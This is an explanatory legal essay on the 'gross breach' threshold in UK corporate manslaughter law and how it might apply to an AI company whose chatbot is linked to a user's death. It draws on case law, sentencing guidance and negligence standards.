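# Gross Breach in Corporate Manslaughter: What Standard Applies to AI Companies

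## Corporate manslaughter and the place of gross breach in it

Corporate manslaughter is a criminal offence in the United Kingdom that only organisations can commit. A company is guilty when the way it manages or organises its activities causes a person's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed that person. Parliament created the offence in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 (the 2007 Act), which came into force on 6 April 2008. In Scotland the offence is called corporate homicide.

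A breach is gross only if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". The jury therefore needs some idea of the expected standard, meaning what it could reasonably have expected of this organisation at the time, before it can judge how far the conduct fell below it. Decades of safety law and official guidance supply most of that standard for a builder or a mine operator, but its source is much less clear for a company whose chatbot had been advising someone who then died.

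### The elements of the offence

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, and the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance breaks the offence into five elements:

- **Organisation.** The defendant must be a body of a kind that the 2007 Act covers, which includes any company, British or foreign, so long as the harm that led to the death occurred in the UK.
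- **Duty of care.** The organisation must have owed the person who died a duty under the ordinary civil law of negligence to take reasonable care for their safety, for example as their employer or as a supplier of goods or services.
- **Gross breach.** The organisation must have broken that duty by conduct far below the expected standard.
- **Senior management.** The way in which senior managers, meaning those with significant roles in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, managed or organised its activities must have been a substantial element in the breach.
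- **Causation.** The breach must have made a more than minimal contribution to the death, though it need not have been the only cause or the main one.

A death alone does not prove corporate manslaughter. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007), an organisation is not liable where the management of an activity included reasonable safeguards and someone died anyway.

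An AI company could contest any of the five elements. If the prosecution has proved all of them except gross breach, the jury decides whether the breach was gross. The judge decides whether a duty of care existed, because the 2007 Act treats this as a question of law, and makes any findings of fact needed to decide it. (In the trial of an individual for gross negligence manslaughter, the older common law offence, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty.) The judge can also stop a case if the evidence of gross breach is too weak to put to the jury. This happened in 2016, when Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust faced trial over a woman's death after a caesarean section. The barristers Sikand and Briggs report in *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)* that the judge found the alleged failings nowhere near serious enough to be criminal and ruled that there was no case to answer.

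The penalty is a fine. The 2007 Act sets no upper limit, but the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline, which courts in England and Wales must normally follow, gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million. The figure depends largely on turnover. For an organisation turning over more than £50 million a year, the starting point in the more serious category is £7.5 million. The largest AI developers have turnovers very far above that threshold, so a judge may need to go outside the range to reach a proportionate sentence. Courts can also order a company to publicise its conviction or to put right the failings behind the death. No individual can be guilty of corporate manslaughter, even as an accessory, so prosecutors must charge a director with a different offence.

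### Why Parliament created the offence

Before 2008 prosecutors could charge a company with gross negligence manslaughter, but the common law made a conviction very hard to get. Because a company has no mind of its own, the courts looked for a senior individual who could be said to embody it, its "controlling mind". The company was guilty only if that one person was personally guilty of gross negligence. Lawyers call this the identification principle.

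The weakness of the controlling-mind rule showed after the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a cross-Channel ferry, capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing about 190 people. Green's *The story of corporate manslaughter* places the sinking among a run of disasters in those years that seemed to result from organisational failures, including the King's Cross fire and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Prosecutors charged the ferry's operator, P&O, with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in 1990, when the judge directed the jury to acquit the company because the evidence could not support a manslaughter conviction against anyone senior enough to count as its controlling mind. The controlling mind is easy to identify in a firm with one hands-on director, who is often close to the accident, but in a large company responsibility can be spread so thinly that no single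 person carries enough of it.

For companies, the 2007 Act replaced gross negligence manslaughter with corporate manslaughter. Jurors now look at how the organisation as a whole ran the activity, and they can add together the failings of several people. But Parliament kept the old threshold. The CPS says the requirement of a gross breach reflects "the same standard of culpability as the common law offence".

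Since June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation commits an offence whenever one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) argues that a company could now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter under section 250. That reading has to be reconciled with the 2007 Act, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies. Even if it is right, the prosecution would still have to prove gross negligence by a particular manager.

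### What section 8 requires of the jury

Section 8 of the 2007 Act applies once the court has established a duty of care and the jury must decide whether the breach was gross. It lists matters for the jury (the section 8 factors), which do not all have the same status.

Section 8(2) requires the jury to consider whether the evidence shows that the organisation broke any health and safety legislation relevant to the alleged breach. If it did, the jury must also consider how serious that failure was and how great a risk of death it created. The Act defines "health and safety legislation".

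Section 8(3) allows, but does not require, the jury to consider two things. The first is how far the evidence shows "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organisation that were likely to have encouraged such a failure or produced tolerance of it. The second is any relevant health and safety guidance from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation.

Under section 8(4), the jury may consider anything else it thinks relevant. The CPS gives as examples an earlier near miss, a company's failure to follow its own written procedures, and evidence of cost-cutting.

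The CPS guidance and Sikand and Briggs both describe the section 8 factors as matters that the jury "must" consider, but the statute makes only the questions about health and safety legislation mandatory. The passage on attitudes and practices in section 8(3) refers to "any such failure", meaning a failure to comply with that legislation. In a lightly regulated industry, a company may have broken no such legislation. Evidence that its managers disregarded safety would then fall outside the words of section 8(3), and the prosecution would have to bring it in through section 8(4).

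An organisation can break health and safety law without committing corporate manslaughter. In June 2025, after more than 125 hours of deliberation, a jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter over the death of a patient at Goodmayes Hospital, but convicted it under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (HSWA), the main British health and safety statute. Juries give no reasons, so the acquittal may have been based on senior management's role or causation rather than on whether the breach was gross.

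### The record of prosecutions

Prosecutions are rare. The CPS's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, a reply to a freedom of information request, counts 40 between 2011 and 2023, with 29 guilty verdicts and 11 not guilty. There were eight in 2015, the most in any year, and none in 2018 or 2019. Holder (2024), in *Deadly oversight*, reports a later CPS answer that brings the totals to 43 cases and 32 convictions. Holder, who campaigned for the law, recalls that supporters had projected around 45 cases a year.

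Other counts differ a little. In mid-2025, Sikand and Briggs gave 40 prosecutions and 32 convictions, but their table includes Northern Irish cases, which the CPS does not handle, and lists one company, Lion Steel, as acquitted. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) records that Lion Steel pleaded guilty and was fined £480,000. The totals are therefore approximate, with a little over 40 prosecutions by 2024 and roughly three in four ending in conviction. There appear to have been no prosecutions in Scotland, according to trade union research cited by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA).

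The typical defendant is a small firm in a physically dangerous trade. Sikand and Briggs find that manufacturing and labouring cases are the most common, with roofing and waste management also frequent. Of the 25 companies convicted by April 2017, Northumbria University classes only one, CAV Aerospace, as large. Most of the dead were employees, and only four prosecutions by then concerned deaths outside the workplace. One was of a boating company whose customer, an 11-year-old girl, died after falling from an inflatable towed by a speedboat. Cases like hers most closely resemble a death involving a chatbot, where the person who dies is likely to be a user of the product.

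Sikand and Briggs suggest that the tilt towards small firms arises because the more layers an organisation has, the harder it is to identify its senior management and to trace the death to their decisions. So the 2007 Act has only partly solved the problem that made the P&O case fail. The Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 may show how much of that problem remains. In October 2026, after a nine-year police investigation, prosecutors were still weighing charges. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports lawyers' warnings about the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility.

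Past cases also give little guidance on what "gross" means. About two-thirds of the convictions up to 2017 followed guilty pleas, so in those cases no jury had to decide whether the breach was gross.

Some recent cases arose outside building sites and factories. Kingsley Napley reports that, in the year to August 2026, UK Athletics pleaded guilty over the death of the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei in 2017, and a day nursery pleaded guilty over the death of a 14-month-old child. Early in October 2026, South West Lakes Trust, a charity that manages lakes and reservoirs, and Burdon Grange Care Home were charged. Civil Society's *Charity charged with corporate manslaughter over boat deaths* (2026) reports that two people died in June 2022 when a boat designed for wheelchair users capsized on Roadford Lake in Devon during a day trip from the home.

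At the start of December the CPS announced charges over the collapse of the boiler house at Didcot A Power Station, which killed four demolition workers in February 2016. Yakutina, in *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*, names the two companies charged with corporate manslaughter as Coleman and Company Limited and Bluebell (Leeds) Ltd. Five men face other charges, including gross negligence manslaughter, and the first hearing is due on 25 February 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of these four organisations committed a gross breach. The Didcot charges came almost eleven years after the collapse, which gives some sense of how long such cases can take.

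### AI companies and the missing benchmark

As of early December 2026, no police force is publicly reported to have investigated an AI company under the 2007 Act, and no prosecutor is reported to have charged one. The litigation over deaths linked to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is mostly American and civil. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, adding to what Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* calls "mounting litigation". In October the campaigning legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits allege negligence. A court could uphold them without deciding whether OpenAI's conduct fell far below the expected standard, and it would apply a lower standard of proof than a criminal court does.

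The first conviction under the 2007 Act shows what a British jury would be missing. In 2008 a geologist working for Cotswold Geotechnical, a firm with eight employees and one director, died when the unsupported walls of a trial pit collapsed on him. HSWA applied to the firm as his employer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main body that enforces HSWA in Great Britain, had already advised the firm about the danger of unsupported pits, and according to Northumbria University the firm did not follow that advice. The prosecution could point to a statute, official guidance and a specific warning, and the jury convicted the firm.

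Parliament wrote section 8 with fields in mind where safety laws already exist and an enforcing authority publishes guidance on how to meet them. AI developers have little of either, and much of their safety work relies on their own methods and documents. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Several developers also publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Section 8(4) would allow a jury to consider red-team results or a broken promise in a framework, but it sets no standard for how much testing, or how strong a safeguard, jurors could reasonably have expected of the company.

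## What "far below what can reasonably be expected" means

A jury applying section 1(4)(b) of the 2007 Act must decide what standard was expected of the company and how far below it the company's conduct fell. In civil negligence, a company owes damages if it falls below the standard at all and someone suffers harm as a result, and the damages can be as high for a small shortfall as for a large one.

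Suppose any careful developer would test how its chatbot responds to suicidal users over long conversations before releasing it. One company tests too few conversations and misses a fault. A rival skips the tests altogether to meet a launch date. If each product then contributes to a user's death, both companies are negligent, but only the rival is in obvious danger of a manslaughter conviction, because it did none of the testing expected of it. A jury would find it hard to say that the first company fell *far* below the standard.

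In the sentencing remarks for *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited* (2012), the Manchester Crown Court judge found a gross breach because the company "did far less than was required". Steven Berry, a maintenance worker, had gone up to repair a leak in the factory roof and fell 13 metres through a fibreglass rooflight. Lion Steel had devised a way of working that kept staff off the fragile parts of the roof, and the prosecution's expert accepted that such a system could be proper. But the company had not trained Berry for the work, given him a harness, or provided boards or barriers to discourage him from taking a short cut, though these measures would not have been expensive.

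According to the explanatory notes' *Commentary on Sections*, a company that had reasonable safeguards is not liable for a death. It has met the expected standard, so there is no breach for the jury to call gross. Lion Steel had safeguards, but they were not reasonable. Similarly, a developer does not automatically escape liability because its chatbot displays a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide. The jury would still have to decide whether that was enough and, if not, how far below the expected standard it fell.

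### From Adomako to the 2007 Act

The modern threshold comes from a 1994 decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako; Regina v Holloway*, known as *Adomako*. An anaesthetist failed to notice that a tube had come away from the ventilator during an operation, and the patient died. The Lords rejected the defence's argument that recklessness should replace gross negligence as the test for manslaughter. Under Lord Mackay's test, the jury uses the ordinary law of negligence to decide whether the defendant breached a duty of care, then decides whether the breach caused the death. Finally, it considers whether the defendant departed so far from the proper standard, given the risk of death, that the conduct "should be judged criminal".

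Two years later the official law reform body for England and Wales proposed different words. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) recommended a new offence for individuals, "killing by gross carelessness". In its main form the prosecution would have to prove that:

- the defendant's conduct caused the death;
- a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen an obvious risk of death or serious injury, which the defendant was also capable of appreciating;
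- the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected in the circumstances.

For companies, the Law Commission recommended a parallel offence that did not require an obvious risk. It kept "far below" because it saw the corporate offence as a last resort for cases where existing sanctions, such as those in HSWA, seemed inadequate.

Parliament did not enact the Law Commission's proposed offence for individuals, but it put the proposal's "far below" wording into section 1(4)(b) almost unchanged. A director charged with gross negligence manslaughter is therefore judged by the *Adomako* test, while the company is judged by the "far below" test. The Law Commission is now reviewing homicide law again. If it recommends a new definition of gross negligence for individuals, Parliament will have to decide whether to change the corporate offence to match.

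Officially, the change of wording did not lower the threshold. The *Commentary on Sections* says juries used to ask whether conduct was "so negligent as to be criminal", and in practice the old language has survived. The CPS tells prosecutors that courts will often direct juries in common law terms, with phrases such as "truly, exceptionally bad". The law firm Hickman & Rose reports that judges in some recent corporate manslaughter trials directed juries that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough".

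That direction comes from the trial that led to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Misra & Anor, R v* (2004). Two junior doctors had failed to recognise that a patient was gravely ill with an infection after a knee operation. The trial judge told the jury to look for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad".

These phrases could lead a jury to a different verdict from the one the statutory words would produce. Causing death by dangerous driving, a separate offence from manslaughter, also depends on conduct "far below" what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. So "far below" does not necessarily mean bad enough for manslaughter. The word "exceptionally" also invites a comparison with how other people behave, whereas section 1(4)(b) compares the conduct with what the jury could reasonably expect. If every chatbot developer skipped a cheap and obvious check, skipping it would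 not be exceptional, but it might still fall far below the expected standard.

Higher courts have had few opportunities to settle the point because convictions under the Act are rarely appealed, as Roper (2022) observes in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. The best reading is probably that Parliament wanted to keep the threshold as high as before but drop the old formula. A judge could then use "exceptionally bad" to tell the jury how serious the failure must be, as long as the jury still measured how far the conduct fell below what could reasonably be expected.

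### How much the risk of death matters

For an individual, the risk of death is part of the definition of the offence. The Court of Appeal held in *Misra* that a risk of even serious injury is not enough. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance quotes a later judgment, from 2016, under which it must be reasonably foreseeable that the breach gives rise to a "serious and obvious risk of death". In *Regina v Zaman*, a 2017 appeal, the court framed this as what a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen.

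The requirement can protect someone who was plainly careless. In *Rose v Regina*, also from 2017, an optometrist had examined a boy who died five months later of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The prosecution said she had failed, without good reason, to examine his eyes properly and so had missed the signs. The Law Gazette reported that the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, holding that a jury must judge the risk from the information available at the moment of the breach, without taking into account what she would have known if she had done her job.

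In a passage quoted by the barrister Stern (2017), the court warned that professionals would otherwise commit manslaughter by omitting routine eye or blood tests that happened to matter. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads the case as requiring that the risk actually was obvious to the defendant, not just that it ought to have been. In *R v Broughton* (2020), the Court of Appeal kept the requirement and described a serious risk of death as something much more than minimal or remote.

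For the corporate offence, the CPS advises that prosecutors need not prove a serious and obvious risk of death, because a company is an inanimate body that cannot foresee anything. This follows the reasoning of the Law Commission, which thought it "a logical impossibility" to imagine a human being in the same position as a corporation. The jury can still consider whether the danger was, or should have been, obvious to people inside the company, and recklessness among senior managers would be strong evidence of a gross breach.

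This matters greatly to a developer that never ran the test that would have exposed a lethal fault. An engineer charged personally could rely on *Rose*, but the company could not rely on it in the same way, because the jury might treat the failure to run the test as the shortfall itself.

The company's lawyers could still reintroduce obviousness through the full *Misra* direction, which also referred to "indifference to an obviously serious risk to the life" of the patient. If a judge read those words to a jury trying a company, the prosecution would in effect have to prove that the risk was obvious, a requirement Parliament left out of the corporate offence.

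Under section 8(2)(b) of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, the jury must consider the degree of risk only if the company broke health and safety legislation. Otherwise, section 8(4) allows the jury to consider it if they think it relevant. They probably will, because they are unlikely to find conduct far below the expected standard if nobody could have foreseen worse than a minor injury.

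### Tiny risks and millions of users

Mass-market software makes it harder to say how large a risk is, because a risk that is minute for each user can make it close to certain that someone will die. If a fault in a chatbot adds one in five million to each user's chance of dying in a given year, and the chatbot has 50 million users, the expected number of extra deaths is ten a year.

A charge of gross negligence manslaughter would probably depend on the risk to an individual. *Misra* concerns the life of a person to whom the defendant owes a duty, and a risk of one in five million is remote in the ordinary sense of the word. The prosecution has more scope to argue from the total risk under the corporate offence, which concerns how a company manages or organises its activities, because a company runs a chatbot for all its users at once. Section 8(2)(b) does not specify whether the jury should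 consider the risk to one person or to everyone exposed. But it refers to the risk that the *failure* posed, and when a failure affects the whole service, the natural reading includes the total risk across all users.

Total deaths cannot be the only test, though. Cars, ladders and medicines all kill a predictable number of people, but their makers do not commit manslaughter merely by selling a lot of them. A popular product does more good as well as more harm, and the Law Commission expected juries to weigh the likelihood and extent of the harm against the social utility of the activity and the cost and practicability of reducing the risk.

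When a safeguard has a fixed cost, the cost per life saved falls as the number of users grows. If the safeguard costs *C* and lowers each user's annual risk of death by *p*, then with *N* users the cost of preventing one death in the first year is *C* ÷ (*N* × *p*). Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and removes the fault just described. Each death prevented would cost £1 billion for a service with 10,000 users and £200,000 for one with 50 million. A jury could reasonably excuse the small service for going without the safeguard but be appalled that the large one did. This argument applies only to measures with a largely fixed cost, such as retraining a model or fixing a filter. Having people review every risky conversation costs more as the number of users grows, so its cost per life saved falls much less with scale.

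An average can also hide a much higher risk to a small group. If the entire extra risk in this example fell on the one user in a thousand who was already in a suicidal crisis, each of those people would face an extra risk of one in 5,000. And if someone describes a plan to kill themselves in a conversation, the average across 50 million users is almost useless for judging the danger to that person. The prosecution would emphasise the risk to the vulnerable group, and the defence would emphasise the average across all users. The prosecution's argument becomes stronger the more the company could have known about which users were in danger.

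### "Of the organisation in the circumstances"

The words "of the organisation in the circumstances" tie the standard to a particular company at a particular time. The Law Commission thought it neither practicable nor desirable to list the relevant circumstances in legislation, and Parliament did not list them.

An organisation's size is the most obvious factor that might affect what can reasonably be expected of it. The Sentencing Guidelines Council's *Corporate Manslaughter & Health and Safety Offences Causing Death* (2010), which a new guideline replaced in 2016, said that the law must expect the same standard of behaviour from large and small organisations. But it added that a large one may have less excuse for failing, since it may have better access to expertise, advice and training. The Council was writing about punishment, but its reasoning fits section 1(4)(b) well. Lack of expertise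 excuses a company from some precautions, but does little to justify taking on work that needs that expertise. For example, a start-up that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model cannot be expected to run a research laboratory, but it can be expected not to offer the chatbot to distressed teenagers if it has no idea how the model behaves with them.

A leading AI developer would have trouble claiming that it lacked money or skill, but it might still be hard to convict. Roper counted 13 failed prosecutions up to April 2021, five of them against large or very large organisations, and suggests that legal budgets are part of the reason. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust spent nearly £500,000 on its successful defence.

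Circumstances also include what the company knew. *Rose* concerned an individual, but its requirement that a breach be judged as of the time it happened makes equal sense for a company, because nobody can reasonably expect an organisation to act on research published after the death. Jurors may find this hard to do. When the Law Commission consulted on its proposals, the Chamber of Shipping, a trade body, warned that a jury always knows the risk came about and may be strongly tempted to conclude that the company should have foreseen it.

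Knowledge from long before the death can count heavily against a company. Berry died less than two months after the 2007 Act came into force, and Lion Steel argued that the prosecution could not rely on earlier events. The judge in Manchester Crown Court ruled that a jury could not convict the company for what it did before the Act, but could consider what senior managers had already learned when deciding whether a later breach was gross. In 2006 an HSE inspector had told the company to put up notices warning people away from fragile roofs, and managers still knew this in 2008. The standard for a chatbot can likewise rise after launch, so a safeguard that was defensible then may be far too little a year later, after reports of users coming to harm.

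Finally, the jury applies the standard to the *organisation* as a whole. Roper explains that courts applying the common law refused to combine the acts or omissions of several people to make a company guilty. The Law Commission preferred to look directly at how the company was run rather than add up the faults of individual directors, since it is often possible to say what a company did or failed to do without investigating what each director knew. The 2007 Act broadly takes the same approach. The CPS adds that senior managers' failings need not be gross in themselves; they need only contribute substantially to a state of affairs that was gross as a whole.

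Suppose one team at an AI company shortens its safety tests, another leaves complaints unread, and an executive approves a launch without asking about either. Each failing might be ordinary carelessness, but together they could leave users with almost no protection. To show that a breach was gross, the prosecution can combine only failings that belong to that breach, because section 1(4)(b) refers to the conduct "alleged to amount to a breach of that duty".

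Lion Steel shows how differently a company and its directors can fare. The judge threw out the manslaughter charges against two of the company's three directors, and commented on the high threshold the appeal courts had set for individuals. The company then pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter, and prosecutors dropped what remained of the case against the directors. The judge placed responsibility for the breach with the director in charge of the factory, so the case does not clearly illustrate combining different people's failings.

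### The circularity objection

Critics of *Adomako* have long complained that its test goes round in a circle. Set out step by step, the objection runs like this:

1. A negligent person commits manslaughter only if the negligence was gross.
2. The jury decides whether it was gross by asking whether it was bad enough to be criminal.
3. Whether conduct is criminal depends on whether it meets the definition of a crime.
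4. So the jury has to know whether the conduct was a crime in order to decide whether it was a crime, and the definition gives no independent guidance.
5. People therefore cannot tell in advance which conduct the law forbids.
6. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to define offences clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions.
7. The offence therefore breaches Article 7.

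The Law Commission agreed that the test was circular. It said that the test in effect left a question of law to the jury, and that nobody could tell which criteria a jury had applied, because juries give no reasons. The CPS had told it that prosecutors found it hard to judge when to bring a case, and the Commission saw a danger of inconsistent verdicts on similar evidence. Separately, it doubted whether the law on liability for omissions was certain enough for the Convention. Lord Mackay had conceded "an element of circularity" in *Adomako*. He did not think it fatal, because the question is one of degree, and he expected any attempt to define the degree more closely to achieve "only a spurious precision".

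The doctors in *Misra* put the human rights argument to the Court of Appeal, which agreed that it would be compelling if jurors could define the offence themselves. But the court rejected the second step above. Jurors decide whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, it is a crime. They do not decide separately whether it was criminal. Describing the negligence to them as criminal only emphasises how much worse than ordinary negligence the conduct must be.

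The court also distinguished uncertainty about the offence from uncertainty about the verdict. Article 7 requires sufficient rather than absolute certainty, and the elements of manslaughter were clear even if nobody could predict how a particular jury would judge the facts. The same uncertainty arises when juries decide whether someone acted dishonestly or used reasonable force in self-defence. The doctors also argued that if the jury was really deciding a question of law, it should give reasons under Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court answered that the jury was deciding a question of fact, and that the charges and the judge's summing-up made the basis of the verdict easy enough to understand.

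The reply works better for the 2007 Act than it did for the common law. Section 1(4)(b) does not mention criminality, so the test is not circular unless the judge tells jurors to look for conduct "so bad that it amounts to a crime". The test is still vague about how far below reasonable expectations the conduct must fall.

In *Misra*, however, the only vagueness was about how far below the standard the conduct had to fall. Everyone knew roughly what a competent junior doctor does. One expert witness said he would have considered failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed an infection on the patient's readings. An AI company's lawyers could explain the principle to their client, as the court imagined a doctor's lawyer doing, but they could not say with any confidence how much testing or which safeguards a jury would expect.

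A court would probably still uphold the offence against a challenge under Article 7. The offence applies the same standard, "what can reasonably be expected", to every trade, and negligence law has always had to deal with new activities. *Misra* quotes the European Court of Human Rights as accepting that the law "must be able to keep pace with changing circumstances". A company with expert advisers is also better placed than most defendants to work out what might make it liable. But the jury would then have to decide how far the company's conduct fell below a standard that nobody has fixed.

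A jury can sometimes decide that conduct fell far below the expected standard without settling exactly what that standard was. Suppose staff had received repeated reports that the same fault was harming users, and the company had given nobody the job of reading them. No plausible version of the standard would allow that, so jurors could find the conduct far below all of them. Suppose instead that well-informed experts disagreed at the time about whether a chatbot should end a conversation when a user describes a suicide plan. A company that let such conversations continue may have fallen below the stricter experts' standard, but it is hard to see how it fell *far* below what could reasonably be expected.

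On this approach, the lack of a settled standard narrows the offence mainly by protecting companies that made a debatable choice. It gives very little protection to a company that did almost nothing. The approach depends on the judge, because juries give no reasons and nobody can check afterwards whether jurors convicted a company for missing a strict standard they had made up themselves. The prosecution would have to state at the start what the company should have done, and the judge would have to stop the case if the evidence showed only that the company had taken one side of a reasonable disagreement.

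## How courts find the expected standard when practice is new or divided

The duty of care in corporate manslaughter comes from the civil law of negligence, and the CPS tells prosecutors that duties under HSWA do not count. A court deciding what it could expect of an AI company would therefore start with civil cases, many of which concern industries that were still learning how dangerous their work was.

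A civil judge has an easier task than a jury in a manslaughter trial, because the judge only has to decide whether the defendant probably fell below the standard, while the jury must be sure that the company fell far below it.

### Employers and developing knowledge

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968), Mr Justice Swanwick held the engineering firm GKN negligent after Mr Stokes died of cancer of the scrotum. Mr Stokes had set machine tools at one of its factories, where mineral oil soaked his clothes for years. The company's full-time doctor knew that oil could cause the disease and that another employee had died of it, but he neither introduced regular examinations nor properly warned the workforce.

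His summary of the law remains the usual starting point, and it opens the discussion of negligence in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). An employer must act as a reasonable and prudent one would, given what it knows or ought to know. More specifically:

- It may follow a general practice that has long run without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows the practice to be "clearly bad".
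- Where knowledge is developing, it must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns.
- If it knows more than the average employer about a risk, it may have to take more than the average precautions.
- It must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost, inconvenience and probable effectiveness of preventing it.

GKN had a doctor who understood the danger, so the judge expected more of it than of a firm without one.

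Swanwick's rule about general practice did not quite fit *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984). Shipyard workers on Tyneside had gone deaf after decades of noise, so the practice of leaving their ears unprotected had not run without mishap. But for much of that time almost everyone in the industry had accepted deafness as part of the job. Mr Justice Mustill thought people had regarded the risk as an inescapable feature of the industry until 1963, when the government published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker*, and he held the employers liable only for damage done after that.

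Mustill thought an employer could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. The employer had to keep up to date, and sometimes to look for facts that were not obvious. But a court should be "slow to blame" an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

Common practice can therefore excuse a company for a time. In *Thompson* the judge used the publication of an official booklet as a convenient date for ending the excuse. A court dealing with chatbots might have to choose between less clear-cut events, such as a well-publicised death, a research paper or a competitor's decision to add a safeguard.

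### How far a published code protects a company

Mrs Baker began work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, aged 15, and spent the next 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels. She suffered slight hearing loss and some tinnitus, which the trial judge valued at £5,000. An official Code of Practice published in 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. An increase of three decibels doubles the energy of a sound, so Mrs Baker was exposed to roughly a third of the energy that the Code allowed. The Code also contained a warning that keeping to the limit might not remove all risk, because some people are much more susceptible than others.

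Her claim was one of seven test cases against four companies. The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the Code until a consultation paper of 1987 made it widely known that European law would require some protection from 85 decibels. He then allowed employers about two years to act, until 1 January 1990, when new regulations came into force. Mrs Baker lost because her employer was an average one.

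The judge took a stricter view of two larger businesses, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. A Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982 listed the risk of hearing damage after 40 years of work as zero at 80 decibels, 10% at 85 and 21% at 90. The judge found that by early 1983 both companies understood the danger well enough that they needed to act. He would have held them liable from the start of 1985.

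The Court of Appeal chose earlier dates, but by three to two the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's. Lord Dyson explained that a company which follows a relevant code will often have a defence, but that no rule of law makes the code the standard. He gave three examples of codes that might not protect it:

- interested parties had lobbied heavily and got the requirements lowered;
- the code covered a field in which workers, employers and legislators had all been apathetic or fatalistic;
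- the code had not kept up with technology and scientific understanding.

An AI company relying on an industry code should expect the prosecution to explore all three, particularly if developers helped to write it.

Lord Kerr dissented. He thought employers could not rely on the Code in their defence while ignoring its warning. From 1976 they could also use a published British Standard to estimate how many of their workers would lose some hearing from noise below 90 decibels. In his view, an employer's duty extended to the susceptible minority, even if nobody could tell in advance who they were. If a court applied that reasoning to chatbots, a company that knew a small number of users in crisis would be at risk could not defend a safeguard merely by showing that it worked for most users.

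The majority disagreed among themselves about Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. Lord Mance would have treated them like the other employers. He said they had discovered nothing new, but had taken a more cautious view of publications open to any employer. In his view, the trial judge was in effect blaming them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson thought the two companies could be treated differently because they had concluded that the official limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Mance's view did not attract a majority, so the trial judge's distinction survived.

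The disagreement would matter to an AI developer with a strong safety team. If the team finds that the company's chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations, it knows something outsiders do not, and even Lord Mance would expect the company to act on it. If the team instead concludes from published research that the whole industry's age checks are too weak, it has only formed an opinion. On Lord Dyson's approach, that opinion might still raise the standard for the company, at least once management agreed with it.

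The trial judge admitted that it was "not attractive" to treat a company with a safety department more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". Staying ignorant is still risky, because under *Stokes* an employer is also judged on what it ought to know. But the average firms in *Baker* did get some benefit from not asking, since the judge held that the Code relieved them of any duty to work out which of their workers were in danger.

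### Divided opinion, hindsight and lagging industries

Professionals often disagree about the right precaution. In 1954 doctors at Friern Hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without drugs to relax his muscles and with little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors at the time used relaxants or restraint, while others thought these carried their own dangers. In the civil case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

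*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited that defence. A two-year-old boy was struggling to breathe in hospital, and the senior doctor on call did not come. His heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital accepted that the doctor should have attended, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. The case therefore depended partly on whether a competent doctor could have made that choice, and the experts disagreed. The House of Lords held that a court need not accept a body of professional opinion unless it has a logical basis, which means that its supporters must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely. They did not reject the opinion supporting the doctor, and the claim failed.

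AI developers may not count as a profession for this purpose. Anyone can call themselves an AI safety researcher, and no licensing body can strike them off. Still, a court could use *Bolitho* to distinguish expert opinions that weigh the relevant risks from those that merely suit the company. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a chatbot should alert a relative when an adult user mentions suicide. One has considered the chance of saving a life, and the other the chance that people will stop confiding in the chatbot. Both views are defensible. But an expert who said that responsible companies did not test for suicidal conversations because testing delayed their launches would have considered only the company's convenience.

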